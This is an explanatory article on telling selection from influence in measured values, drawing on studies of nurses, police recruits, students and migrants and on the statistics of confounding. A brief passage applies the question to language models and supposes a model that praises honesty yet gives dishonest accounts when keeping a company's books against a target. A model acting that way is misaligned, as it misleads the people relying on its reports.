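# Telling selection from influence in the measured values of people and language models

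## What selection and influence mean when values are measured

Psychologists use "personal values" to mean broad goals that people treat as important across many parts of life, such as helping others, keeping safe or getting ahead. Researchers learn about these values mainly by asking people about them. They then compare the answers with what people do, or with the job, country or circle of friends they have ended up in, and the two tend to match. More recently, researchers have looked for the same kind of match in language models, the AI systems that produce text in response to text. In both people and models, a match alone does not show how it came about.

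Suppose a survey finds that nurses rate caring for others higher than other people do. *Value Preferences of Social Workers* reports a similar result for a related profession: the values of 641 Israeli social workers differed from those of a representative sample of 1,600 Israeli Jews. What could explain such a gap?

People who already cared about others may have been more likely to apply to nursing school, and those who cared less may have been more likely to quit. This is selection: people's values are associated with a setting because those values affected who entered or stayed. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) use an older account from organisational research, in which people are drawn to organisations that suit them, organisations pick people who suit them, and people who don't fit leave. The employer's part is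 easy to forget, but a hospital that interviews for kindness would end up with kind nurses even if every applicant had come for the steady pay.

Alternatively, years of bedside work among colleagues who prize care could raise the importance a nurse gives it. This is influence of the setting on values, which Bardi and colleagues call socialization. Another possibility is a common cause, a third factor behind both the value and the job. Someone who grew up in a family of nurses may have learned at home to value care, and may have become a nurse because that was the job she knew, without either one leading to the other.

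Selection and influence can occur together. Bardi and colleagues cite research in which less agreeable people were more likely to join the military and became even less agreeable after joining.

Selection and influence are hard to tell apart, as a study of nursing students shows. In *Are nurses more altruistic than real estate brokers?*, Jacobsen, Eika and colleagues (2011) gave Norwegian students 100 kroner each to split between themselves and Amnesty International. Nursing students gave away 74.6 kroner on average, and real estate students gave away 61.0. The researchers say their design cannot distinguish self-selection from socialization, because both groups had already chosen and begun their training.

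Lagarde and Blaauw (2014), in *Pro-social preferences and self-selection into jobs*, measured generosity before people took their jobs. In 2008 they had 377 final-year nursing students in South Africa divide 100 rand between themselves and a patient. Three years later they asked where the same people worked. Those who had given more to the patient were more likely to hold a rural post, where conditions are harder and nurses scarcer. The rural job cannot have caused the earlier gift, so this looks like selection, though the effect is modest. Giving everything rather than nothing was associated with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the chance of a rural job, with a standard error of 13 points, and most students differed by far less than that. Rural birth was associated with a rise of 29 points. It is also a plausible common cause, because it might shape both a person's generosity and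 her wish to go home. The link with giving remained when Lagarde and Blaauw included rural birth in their statistical model, which makes that common cause less likely. Their result leaves open whether nursing school had made the students generous. They raise a similar worry about a study of Ethiopian health workers by Serra and colleagues (2010), in which the link between generosity and working for a charity did not hold after the analysis accounted for who had trained in a charity's own institution.

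### Which way influence runs

Researchers who study careers or migration usually use "influence" to mean that a setting changes values. Those who study conduct often mean that values change behaviour, as most theories of values assume. Behaviour can also change values. Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, explain this with self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what matters to them partly by observing what they do. A child who helps a classmate may conclude that she is helpful and rate helping higher afterwards. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues also cite research on Italian adolescents in which aggressive behaviour predicted a later drop in concern for others.

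So a claim about influence has to specify whether the setting affects values, behaviour affects values, or values affect behaviour.

The last of these, the influence of values on behaviour, resembles selection because taking a job is also a behaviour. But selection explains who works on the ward, whereas the influence of values on behaviour explains what a given nurse does there and implies that she would act differently if her values changed.

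### How researchers measure people's values

The most widely used theory comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten values from what people need as organisms, what they need to deal with one another, and what groups need to survive.

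| Value | The goal behind it |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break rules |
| Security | Safety and order, for oneself and for society |
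| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, which closes with stimulation next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. For example, someone who spends an evening working towards a promotion can't spend it helping a friend in trouble. Schwartz sums up the circle in two dimensions. One sets concern for others (universalism and benevolence) against self-enhancement (power and achievement). The other sets openness to change against conservation (tradition, conformity and security).

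Anything else a researcher measures should correlate most positively with one value on the circle, and the correlation should fall steadily on both sides of that value. Among 200 Israeli students, for example, religiosity correlated at 0.48 with tradition, at 0.17 with the neighbouring value of conformity and at −0.21 with hedonism, on the far side of the circle. Nurses who rate benevolence high should therefore rate power and achievement low. That pattern would be good evidence that the questionnaire had measured something real about nurses, but selection, influence of the setting and a common cause would all produce it.

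For large surveys, Schwartz proposed 21 short portraits of a person, two for each value except universalism, which has three. One of the benevolence portraits begins "It's very important to him to help the people around him", and one of the power portraits begins "It is important to him to be rich". Respondents rate how much the person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They don't have to name a value or notice that values are the topic.

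Items do not always closely match the concept they are meant to measure. Nezlek (2024), in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, points out that both benevolence items concern people close to the respondent, and he wrote two more about people in general. This distinction matters for nurses, since most patients arrive as strangers.

The European Social Survey, which questions representative samples across Europe, used the 21 portraits in its first eleven rounds. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced them, which has 20 items and one sentence per portrait. During testing, Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they are now, and the team added the word "now" to the instructions. The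 team also warns against comparing old and new scores directly. A researcher who tracks people across the switch could mistake an effect of the new questionnaire for a change in their values.

Some people rate nearly everything as important and others stay near the middle of the scale, whatever the items are about, so raw answers need to be adjusted. Schwartz argues that conduct depends on trade-offs between values, and therefore on how important a value is to someone relative to their other values. Researchers commonly measure this relative importance by centring, which means subtracting each person's average over all the items from each of their value scores.

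Suppose a nurse and an estate agent took the survey. According to GESIS, a German social science institute, the survey codes "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6, so we first reverse the scores to make higher numbers mean greater importance. The nurse answered the two benevolence items with 1 and 2, which become 6 and 5 and average 5.5. The agent answered 2 to both, so both scores become 5 and the average is 5.

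| | Nurse | Estate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, average of two items | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Power, average of two items | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Average of all 21 items | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Benevolence after centring | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Power after centring | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The nurse scores higher than the agent on benevolence before centring but lower afterwards, because the nurse rated almost everything highly. For each of them, the gap between benevolence and power stays at 1.5 points, because centring subtracts the same number from both scores.

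The nurse's high average may be more than a habit of answering. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that someone who rates many values highly may really be more guided by values, and that centring removes this information. Centring can also change results considerably. In a meta-analysis they discuss, power correlated with agreeableness at −0.57 in centred ratings and at −0.25 in raw ones. Centred scores can also mislead anyone studying change, because they always sum to zero across the items. If a trainee nurse loses interest in wealth and excitement, her centred benevolence score rises even if she cares about others as much as before.

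### Measuring what people do

All of this relies on self-report, and Schwartz raises the concern that people may claim values they do not hold. He cites evidence from Finland and Israel that the wish to look good does not distort the ratings much. A behaviour measure is still a better check. It records what someone does in a concrete situation, separately from what that person says about values.

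Asking people how they behave is a poor substitute for observing them. A nurse who thinks of herself as caring will probably say that she values care and that she often stays late with patients, whether or not she does. Borg and Bardi note that the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire states also inflates positive correlations between ratings. Part of any link between stated values and self-reported behaviour may therefore come from how a person answers questionnaires.

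Other people's reports avoid some of this. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues had teachers rate how the children behaved, though a teacher's view of a child can bias the rating. Nezlek had 1,655 American students make nine choices about dividing points between themselves and an imaginary stranger. Students who mostly shared rated benevolence, universalism and conformity higher, and power, achievement and hedonism lower, than those who favoured themselves. The students made choices rather than describing them, but nobody gained or lost anything as a result. The Norwegian and South African experiments used real money and prevented the experimenters from knowing who had given what.

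A large gift is solid evidence of giving but much weaker evidence of the value behind it. In the second half of the Norwegian experiment, students could repeat the task or choose an option that might spare them the decision, in which case they would get 90 kroner and Amnesty would get nothing. Half of the nursing students, the more generous group, chose this option, compared with about a third of the future estate agents. Jacobsen and colleagues think a sense of duty may explain this better than altruism does.

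### The same question about language models

A language model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers adjust these numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well, over an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In preference optimization, it learns to favour answers that people or other models have marked as better over those marked as worse. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A finished model responds to a prompt, the text a user or program gives it, and researchers can use prompts to ask it what it values, much as they would survey a person.

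A language model doesn't choose its training the way a person chooses to apply to nursing school. Developers choose its training data and which version to release, and users choose which model to work with. A model acting as an agent, carrying out tasks with some independence, can sometimes choose which other agents to deal with. A workable test is to count a choice as selection if it picked between models without changing them, and as influence if it changed the model.

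Choosing the data fails that test because training on the data changes the model. This is influence of the setting on values, however deliberately someone chose the setting. Preference optimization is also influence, though it is easy to mistake for selection because it involves picking the better of two answers. The choice is between answers, and the model changes as a result.

Releasing a model, by contrast, can involve selection. If a company trains five versions, questions each about honesty and publishes the one with the best replies, the published model's stated values are partly a result of selection, like those of nurses who passed the interview. Users also select when they move to a model because they like its cautious manner, as does an agent that keeps working with partners whose stated values resemble its own. These cases count as selection for values only if the choice depended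 on those values, so a company that releases the version that is cheapest to run has not selected for honesty.

Common causes are probably widespread in language models. Pretraining text contains both praise of honesty and many examples of people being honest, and a model could learn to praise honesty separately from learning to be honest.

### What depends on the answer

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a model by the economists Brekke and Nyborg in which low, fixed wages keep nursing attractive mainly to people who want to be important to others. If this kind of selection explains why nurses are generous, a large pay rise might gradually bring in less generous ones. If their training explains it instead, pay should affect nurses' generosity much less, and the curriculum much more.

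Anyone who hopes to improve conduct by changing values assumes that values influence behaviour. Suppose a school gets its pupils to rate kindness higher. If upbringing had produced both the ratings and the kind acts, the ratings may rise without the pupils acting any more kindly. Developers make the same assumption when they train a model to give better answers about honesty, hoping it will act more honestly.

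How far to trust a model in a new situation also depends on how its stated values and behaviour came to agree. A model might say that honesty matters and answer honestly in ordinary conversation. If it learned both from the same examples, they may agree only in situations like those examples, and not when the model is doing a company's accounts with a target to meet. If valuing honesty causes the honest answers, there is more reason to expect honest accounts, though a competing value, such as pleasing the client, could still outweigh it.

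## Why one measurement at one time cannot tell them apart

Suppose researchers survey 400 people, 200 of them nurses, and ask how important it is to them to care for others. They ask each person only once, so the survey is a snapshot.

| | Nurses | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate caring highly | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Do not | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

60% of the nurses rate caring highly, compared with 40% of the others. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance in a sample of 400, but at least three different histories lead to exactly these numbers.

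**Selection.** Before anyone chose a job, 200 of the 400 rated caring highly. Of these, 120 became nurses and 80 did something else. Of the 200 low raters, 80 became nurses and 120 did something else. Nobody's rating changed afterwards.

**Influence of the setting on values.** Values played no part in who became a nurse, so each group began with 100 people who rated caring highly and 100 who rated it low. Over the following years, 20 more nurses came to rate it highly, bringing their total to 120, and 20 people in other jobs stopped rating it highly, leaving 80.

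**Common cause.** Half of the 400 people grew up in a home where someone looked after a sick relative. Of these 200, 150 rate caring highly, 140 became nurses and 105 did both. Of the 200 who grew up in other homes, 50 rate caring highly, 60 became nurses and 15 did both. Neither the rating nor the job affected the other.

| Upbringing | High rater, nurse | High rater, other job | Low rater, nurse | Low rater, other job |
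|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick relative at home | 105 | 45 | 35 | 15 |
| No sick relative at home | 15 | 35 | 45 | 105 |
| Everyone | 120 | 80 | 80 | 120 |

A mixture of selection and influence can produce the same result. If 110 high raters and 90 low raters become nurses, and then 10 nurses move from low to high and 10 non-nurses move from high to low, the survey again finds 120 and 80. A single survey therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to selection and how much to influence. The same is true of a correlation across language models that researchers have tested once each, with shared training data taking the place of upbringing.

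### What further data would reveal

If the researchers had also asked everyone about caring on the day they started work, the influence history would have produced 100 high raters among the new nurses and 100 among the others. Finding 120 and 80 instead would have ruled out that history but not the common cause, because upbringing would already have shaped both the ratings and the choice of job by then.

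To test for the common cause, they would have to compare people with the same upbringing. Among those who grew up with a sick relative, 105 of the 150 high raters and 35 of the 50 low raters became nurses, which is 70% of each group. Among those who did not, 30% of each group became nurses. Once we know someone's upbringing, the rating no longer helps predict their job. In the selection history it still would if upbringing had no effect, because 60% of high raters and 40% of low raters would become nurses whatever home they came from.

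| History | High raters on the first day | Share who became nurses, among people with the same upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 120 nurses, 80 others | 60% of high raters, 40% of low raters |
| Influence | 100 nurses, 100 others | 50% of each |
| Common cause | 120 nurses, 80 others | 70% of each, or 30% of each |

We need both kinds of data. Comparing people with the same upbringing in the original snapshot would not separate selection from influence, because both histories produce the same 60% to 40% gap there.

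All of this assumes that someone recorded upbringing accurately. Suppose one in five people from each kind of home gives the wrong answer about it. In the common-cause history, 67% of high raters who report a sick relative are nurses, compared with 53% of low raters who report one. That leaves 14 points of the original 20-point gap, even though the rating still has no effect on anyone's job. A researcher who thought she had controlled for upbringing would wrongly conclude that she had found selection.

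### Identification

Statisticians call this a problem of identification. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give a definition. Write M for the process that really produced the data, P(M) for the pattern of data it leads to, and θ(M) for the quantity we want to know. Then θ is identified if, for any two processes M and M′ that we consider possible,

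θ(M) ≠ θ(M′) implies P(M) ≠ P(M′).

Data identify a quantity only if any two processes that differ in that quantity also produce different data. Let θ be the number of nurses whose rating rose because of their job. θ is 20 in the influence history, 10 in the mixture and zero in the other two histories. All four produce the same table, so the snapshot does not identify θ.

Even a survey of four million people would give a researcher no grounds for choosing between the histories, though it would measure the 60% and the 40% almost exactly. A published survey's margin of error covers only the uncertainty from questioning a sample, so it can be tiny without any reduction in the uncertainty about which history occurred.

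Whether a quantity is identified depends on which processes we consider possible. Someone who already knew that adults never change their ratings could rule out the influence history. Often the assumption is about the form of the relationships, for instance that each follows a formula with a few unknown numbers. A quantity is parametrically identified if it is identified only under an assumption of this kind, and nonparametrically identified if it is identified without one. A study can therefore report a precise estimate of influence that depends largely on the choice of formula.

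### When the common cause is hidden

In the invented example, upbringing was the only common cause, and the researchers could ask about it. Shalizi and Thomas studied friendships in which nobody has recorded the common cause. They call influence between friends contagion. Selection here takes the form of homophily, the tendency to form ties with people who are already similar. They proved that contagion is not nonparametrically identified if people choose friends partly for unrecorded traits that also affect behaviour, even when researchers observe the same people repeatedly.

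Their proof uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. They call their two friends Ian and Joey. Suppose both are nurses, and the behaviour is staying late with patients. The graph has these arrows:

- Each man's hidden traits, such as patience, affect whether the two become friends.
- Each man's hidden traits also affect how he behaves, at every point in time.
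- Each man's earlier behaviour affects his later behaviour.
- If the two are friends, Joey's earlier behaviour may affect Ian's later behaviour. This is contagion, the arrow the researcher wants to measure.

Now remove the contagion arrow. Another path still connects the two men's behaviour:

Joey's earlier behaviour ← Joey's hidden traits → friendship ← Ian's hidden traits → Ian's later behaviour

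If Joey stays late, he is probably patient. If he is patient and Ian is his friend, Ian is probably patient too, and so will probably stay late. So Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's, although neither has influenced the other.

If we picked two nurses at random, knowing one's patience would not help us predict the other's. It does help when the two are friends, because friends tend to be alike. Friendship here is a collider, a common effect of two things, and looking only at cases where a common effect occurred creates an association between its causes. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, points out that every analysis of pairs of friends restricts the data in this way. Comparing only people with the same hidden traits would block the path, but nobody has recorded those traits.

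#### Why past behaviour does not solve the problem

A common remedy is to control for Ian's past behaviour. The reasoning is that any hidden traits that matter will already have affected it, so comparing people with the same past behaviour should remove the effect of those traits.

Some invented numbers show why this fails. Suppose half of all nurses are patient and stay late in half of all months, while the rest stay late in one month out of ten. Friends are always of the same kind, and nobody influences anybody. If Ian did not stay late last month, the chance that he stays late this month is 39% if Joey stayed late last month and 19% if Joey did not. The difference looks like strong contagion, but it arises because one month of Ian's behaviour is weak evidence about his patience, and Joey's behaviour adds to that evidence. If we knew which kind of nurse Ian was, his chance would be 50%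 or 10% whatever Joey had done.

A longer record of Ian's behaviour would shrink the gap, because his kind never causes his behaviour to change from one month to the next. But traits can also take effect late. Ogburn describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries forced both to give up running. Pat gains weight within a few months and Lee gains it later. Their weights at the start of the year would not help predict this, because the injuries had not yet affected them.

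Shalizi and Thomas found that the path stays open even if researchers also control for recorded traits that do not fully capture the hidden ones, if friendships and traits change over time, or if the graph includes a third person. It also stays open if every relationship between the continuous variables is linear, so a standard regression does not solve the problem.

#### Why one-sided friendships do not solve it either

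Christakis and Fowler proposed a cleverer test in a 2007 study of obesity among friends. Some friendships are one-sided. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey. But their similarity seems to be the same in both directions. So if Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, influence seems to be the explanation.

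But the person someone names can be their closest available match without the reverse being true. In another of Ogburn's examples, Pat names Lee because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee goes to a support group for injured runners and names only Lou, who has exactly the same injury as Lee. Lee is the most like Pat of the people Pat could have named, but Lou is more like Lee than Pat is.

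Shalizi and Thomas checked the test on simulated networks of 400 people with no contagion. Each person had a hidden trait between 0 and 1. Two people with the same trait had a 50% chance of being potential friends, and two at opposite ends of the range had about a 5% chance. People then tended to name friends from the middle of the range. Everyone's behaviour changed over time at a rate that depended only on their own trait.

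In about 77% of 5,000 simulated networks, the named friend's past predicted the namer's behaviour more strongly than the namer's past predicted the friend's. The simulations included no contagion, so a sound test should have given about 50%. Adding earlier measurements reduced the asymmetry but did not remove it. These are toy networks, so we cannot use them to estimate how large the error is in real data. An asymmetry of this kind is poor evidence that obesity spreads between friends, though it may well do so.

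Shalizi and Thomas see two ways to recover identification without strong assumptions about formulas. Researchers could block the path by recording either the hidden traits that affect behaviour or those that affect who becomes friends with whom. Some newer methods estimate hidden traits from the pattern of ties, but they miss any trait that the pattern doesn't reflect, as *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026) acknowledges.

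### A trait that predicts behaviour without causing it

Researchers who study values often ignore friendships and ask only whether people with a certain trait behave in a certain way. Shalizi and Thomas show with another simulation that friendships can distort the results of these studies too.

In the simulation, each person had a fixed trait with two versions and was more likely to have ties with others who shared their version. A coin flip decided each person's initial choice between two options, so trait and choice were unrelated at first. At every step, the computer picked one person and one of that person's friends at random. The person nearly always copied the friend's current choice, and very occasionally took the opposite one, regardless of either person's trait.

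After 3,000 steps in a network of 100 people, one choice had become common among people with one version of the trait. Choice and trait had a statistically significant association in regressions, and within a single run this association reversed and became significant again. In a comparison network, where people had as many friends but did not favour friends who shared their version of the trait, the associations were much weaker.

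People copied their friends, who mostly had the same trait, and chance determined which choice caught on in each circle. Knowing someone's trait therefore told you roughly which circle they belonged to, and so what they had probably copied.

Suppose the trait is how much someone values tradition, and the choice is which newspaper to read. People who value tradition may have friends who value it too, and friends may pick up each other's newspapers. In a survey, valuing tradition would then predict reading a certain paper. This differs from a common cause because the value affected who became friends. But if we changed someone's value and left their friends in place, that person would keep reading the same paper.

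The regressions also treated each person as an independent case, but people who copy each other are not independent. Ogburn gives a formula for how much information is lost as a result. Suppose 200 nurses work on wards of 20, and each nurse's rating of caring correlates at 0.1 with the rating of every colleague on the ward. By her formula, the 200 nurses provide about as much information about nurses' average rating as 69 independent nurses would. Researchers who ignore this will report results as significant too often.

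### Adjusting for what the survey recorded

Most studies of values and behaviour can't follow people for years, so they adjust for people's recorded characteristics, called covariates. This is the same operation as comparing nurses with the same upbringing. In *Using Culture and Identities to Improve Models of Action*, for example, Miles (2015) used one round of the European Social Survey, with 47,537 respondents in 25 countries, to find out how widely values predict behaviour.

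Miles used the two dimensions of Schwartz's circle: concern for others against self-enhancement, and conservation against openness to change. He related them to 15 behaviours that respondents reported about themselves:

| Area | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Religion | Attending services, praying |
| Social life | Meeting friends, relatives or colleagues, taking part in social activities |
| Family | Ever having divorced, doing housework |
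| Treatment of others | Caring for someone at home, helping relatives elsewhere, dishonest acts |
| Politics | Voting, activism |
| Use of time | Television, radio, newspapers, the internet |

The covariates were 19 characteristics, including age, sex, education, income, health, religiosity, political orientation and trust in other people. Hardly any two respondents match on all 19, so within each country Miles used the covariates to predict each person's position on a value dimension, and sorted people with similar predictions into groups of about 25. People in a group had similar predicted values but different actual values, and he compared them to see whether their behaviour differed too. He also checked that the covariates were no longer noticeably related to values within the groups.

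In the average country, at least one of the two dimensions predicted 59% of the behaviours, ranging from 27% in Hungary to 87% in Germany. Each behaviour had two chances to pass the usual 5% threshold, so we would expect about 10% to pass by luck. Most of these associations are therefore probably real. Values predicted both measures of social life in 92% of countries but voting in only 24%.

The adjustment makes some common causes much less likely. If older people both value tradition more and watch more television, for example, age alone could link the two. Comparing people whose age and other circumstances predict the same values should remove most of that link.

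Adjusting for covariates cannot remove a common cause that is not among them. The 19 covariates include nothing about respondents' childhoods or how their friends behave, so a shared upbringing and copying among friends both remain possible explanations. For six behaviours, including voting, divorce and television, the association with at least one value dimension was positive in some countries and negative in others. Miles takes this to mean that people express the same values differently in different societies. Copying among friends could also produce such reversals, though in a country of millions, chance differences between separate circles of friends would partly cancel out.

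The direction of influence is also uncertain, and Miles says he had to assume it. The survey asked whether people had ever divorced and what dishonest acts they had committed in the past five years, but it asked only about their current values. A man who divorced twenty years ago may value tradition less because of the divorce. Adjusting for age or income cannot show whether he already valued it less when he married.

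Adjustment can even add bias, because a snapshot doesn't show which covariates came first. Going to services may make people more religious, and so may valuing tradition. Religiosity would then be a collider, like friendship in the proof, and comparing only equally religious people would distort the link between going to services and valuing tradition.

Martin and Lembo raise another objection in *On the Other Side of Values* (2020), arguing that Schwartz's portraits measure part of personality. Respondents rate how much they resemble the person described, and it is hardly surprising if people who resemble someone who does something also do it themselves. One tradition portrait, for instance, describes someone who tries to follow the customs handed down by religion and family. Someone who prays every day can hardly deny the resemblance, so if this rating predicts prayer, we have learned little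 about why people pray. Adjusting for covariates cannot fix this, because the question itself overlaps with the behaviour. Miles replies to a similar worry by citing research in which values and personality are related but distinct. The objection also has less force for behaviours such as using the internet, which none of the portraits mention and which values predicted in more than three quarters of the countries.

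Miles tried to establish the direction of influence with a second study, an online survey of 907 people. Participants first answered the value questions. Later, each received ten tickets for a real raffle and could give some to the next participant. The gift came after the value questions, so it cannot have changed the answers. To test whether values affect decisions without deliberation, he also had people remember an eight-digit number while they decided how many tickets to give. Some had an easy number (20002000) and others a hard one.

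Among those with the hard number, people well above average in concern for others had a 23% chance of giving fewer than five tickets, compared with 44% for people well below average. Among those with the easy number, values made little difference. But only the numbers were assigned at random, so a generous upbringing could still explain both the ratings and the gifts. Miles accepts that his causal interpretation depends on having adjusted for the right variables.

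### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When researchers cannot rule out a hidden common cause, they can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would need to be to explain their result. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, applies this method to the problem that Shalizi and Thomas raised, using an existing formula that also works for the 400 people.

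Suppose a hidden trait is a times as common among high raters as among low raters, and people with the trait are b times as likely to become nurses. The trait alone can then make high raters at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

times as likely as low raters to be nurses. In the snapshot, 60% of high raters and 40% of low raters are nurses, a ratio of 1.5. A sick relative at home was three times as common among high raters (150 against 50) and made nursing 2.33 times as likely (70% against 30%). The formula gives a maximum of about 1.62, so this upbringing is strong enough to explain the whole gap, as we know it did in the common-cause history. A trait with a and b both equal to 1.5 could produce a ratio of only 1.13. If a and b are equal, each has to be at least 2.37 to account for everything.

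A researcher then has to use knowledge from outside the data to judge whether a trait that strong is plausible. Clark's example is the American bank bailout of 2008, which the House of Representatives rejected and then passed in amended form four days later, after 58 members had switched from no to yes. Members' second votes were associated with the first votes of colleagues they had ties to. That association remains after allowing for mild hidden similarity between connected members, but not after allowing for moderate or strong similarity. Connected politicians often share an ideology and face similar pressure from voters, so the association is fairly weak evidence that votes spread from one member to another.

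The calculation also covers only common causes. Even if we showed that no plausible trait explains the gap between nurses and other people, we would still not know whether the nurses already cared more when they applied or came to care more on the ward.

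## Comparing people before, during and after a change of setting

The invented survey of 400 people did not measure their values on their first day at work. A study that does this and then follows people over time has five steps.

1. Predict which values suit the setting before looking at the data. With ten values to compare, some difference will often turn up by chance, and it is easy to think of a reason for it afterwards.
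2. Measure newcomers' values before they enter, or as soon afterwards as possible.
3. Choose a comparison group. Most people rate benevolence as their most important value, so it means little if new nurses do the same.
4. Measure the newcomers again once the setting has had time to affect them, and preferably the comparison group too. Values drift with age. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024), which covers 11 years, people who joined the panel before the age of 50 moved towards more socially focused values. Trainee nurses might do so wherever they worked.
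5. Check who dropped out, because the people who remain may differ from those who left.

If newcomers already have the predicted values when they enter the setting, that suggests selection. If their values then move further in the predicted direction and the comparison group's do not, that suggests the setting influenced them.

Bardi and colleagues followed police recruits, university students and migrants. They concluded that people tend to enter settings that already fit their values, and that those values adapt further mainly when many parts of a person's life change at once. The evidence about fit at entry is stronger than the evidence about later change.

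### Police recruits

Bardi and colleagues expected police work to suit people who value conformity, because officers enforce laws they may disagree with. They also expected it to suit people who value power, because officers exercise authority, and to be a worse fit for people who value self-direction. They made no prediction about security, because officers protect public safety but risk their own safety.

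In the second week of training at an English police force, 81 recruits filled in a questionnaire. They had sworn an oath and received their uniforms, but had trained only in the classroom. Nine months later, after recruits had begun making arrests alongside experienced officers, 63 recruits took part. The analysis covers only the 39 who answered both times, and compares them with 912 British people of the same ages who had answered the European Social Survey.

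| | Prediction for police | Gap from the public at entry | Change over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Higher | +0.73 | −0.17 |
| Power | Higher | +0.56 | 0.00 |
| Self-direction | Lower | −0.21 | +0.10 |

The two columns of numbers use different units, so their sizes can't be compared. All three gaps at entry were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. None of the changes was significant, and conformity and self-direction moved slightly away from what police work was supposed to encourage.

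A real change could go undetected in a sample of 39 people, and the published figures allow a rough calculation of how large it could be. For conformity, the 95% interval for the average change runs from about −0.38 to +0.04 points on a nine-point scale, so the recruits probably did not become more conformist in those nine months. For power, it runs from about −0.4 to +0.4, which allows a shift of a third of a standard deviation in either direction, so they may well have come to value power more.

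The questionnaire also measured power worse than any other value. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items for one value rise and fall together. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, and for power at the start of training it was 0.31. Recruits who rated social power highly tended to rate wealth slightly lower, so Bardi and colleagues dropped the wealth item, which raised alpha to 0.47. This was reasonable, since few people join the police to get rich, but they decided it after seeing the data. Random error of this kind makes a real change harder to detect, though it does not push an average up or down.

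Some of the gap at entry may come from the wording of the questionnaires. The recruits rated abstract values such as "authority", whereas the survey respondents compared themselves with short portraits of people. Bardi and colleagues rescaled each rating against the person's own average and spread, but this can't guarantee that equally conformist people would get the same score on both questionnaires. The force had also chosen these recruits, so the gap may partly reflect whom the police wanted.

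### Psychology and business students

The student study avoids the wording problem because everyone answered the same questionnaire. Bardi and colleagues expected psychology students to rate benevolence and universalism higher, and power lower, than business students did. They expected both groups to rate achievement equally, because British students who want to become clinical psychologists need top grades.

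Psychology and business students at an English university answered a survey at the start of each of the three years of their degree. The analysis covers the 131 psychology students and 65 business students who answered every time. Separately, 107 prospective students who were fairly or completely sure of their choice of subject answered questions 8 to 11 months before the course began. The table shows how much higher or lower psychology students scored than business students.

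| | Prospective students | Start of year 1 | Start of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.35 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| Universalism | +0.52 | +0.51 | +0.32 |
| Power | −1.29 | −1.19 | −1.09 |

If the courses had instilled these values, all three gaps should have grown. The gap in benevolence grew, but the other two shrank, and neither group's average changed significantly on any of the three values.

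A few weeks among psychologists are unlikely to have caused the gaps in the year 1 survey, which took place during the first month of term, because the gaps were about as large among prospective students. Choosing psychology might itself have made someone value caring more, since people tend to justify decisions they have made. Bardi and colleagues found no significant difference between prospective students and first-years in the same subject, which counts against a change during the final months before the course. That comparison would not detect a change that came earlier, when a pupil first settled on psychology.

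These results are also compatible with the common-cause history, in which upbringing produces both the value and the choice of job. Sex was another possible common cause, because 110 of the 131 psychology students were women, compared with 28 of the 65 business students, and women on average rate benevolence higher and power lower than men do. Adjusting for sex made no significant difference to the results. Bardi and colleagues accept that personality traits or needs might still explain both the values and the choice of subject.

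They did find that psychology students who were considering a career in management in their third year had come to value power more since their first year, and that those considering a lucrative career had come to value benevolence less. The survey included questions about careers only in the third year, so it cannot show whether the prospect of such a career changed the students' values or the change in values made the career attractive.

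### Polish migrants to Britain

Bardi and colleagues based their predictions for the migrants on a comparison of 576 people in Britain with 471 in Poland, all aged 20 to 40. The British respondents rated self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and benevolence higher, and tradition, conformity, security and power lower. If values had helped determine who moved, migrants should have differed from people in Poland in the same ways soon after arriving.

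The first online survey reached 418 Poles who had been in Britain for up to three months and planned to stay for at least two years. Two more surveys followed at nine-month intervals. The analysis covers the 151 people who answered all three and stayed in Britain. At the first survey, they differed from people in Poland in the predicted direction on six of the eight values, but not on hedonism or benevolence.

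Over the next 18 months, only self-direction and power changed significantly.

| | People in Poland | Migrants soon after arrival | Migrants 18 months later | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Power | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

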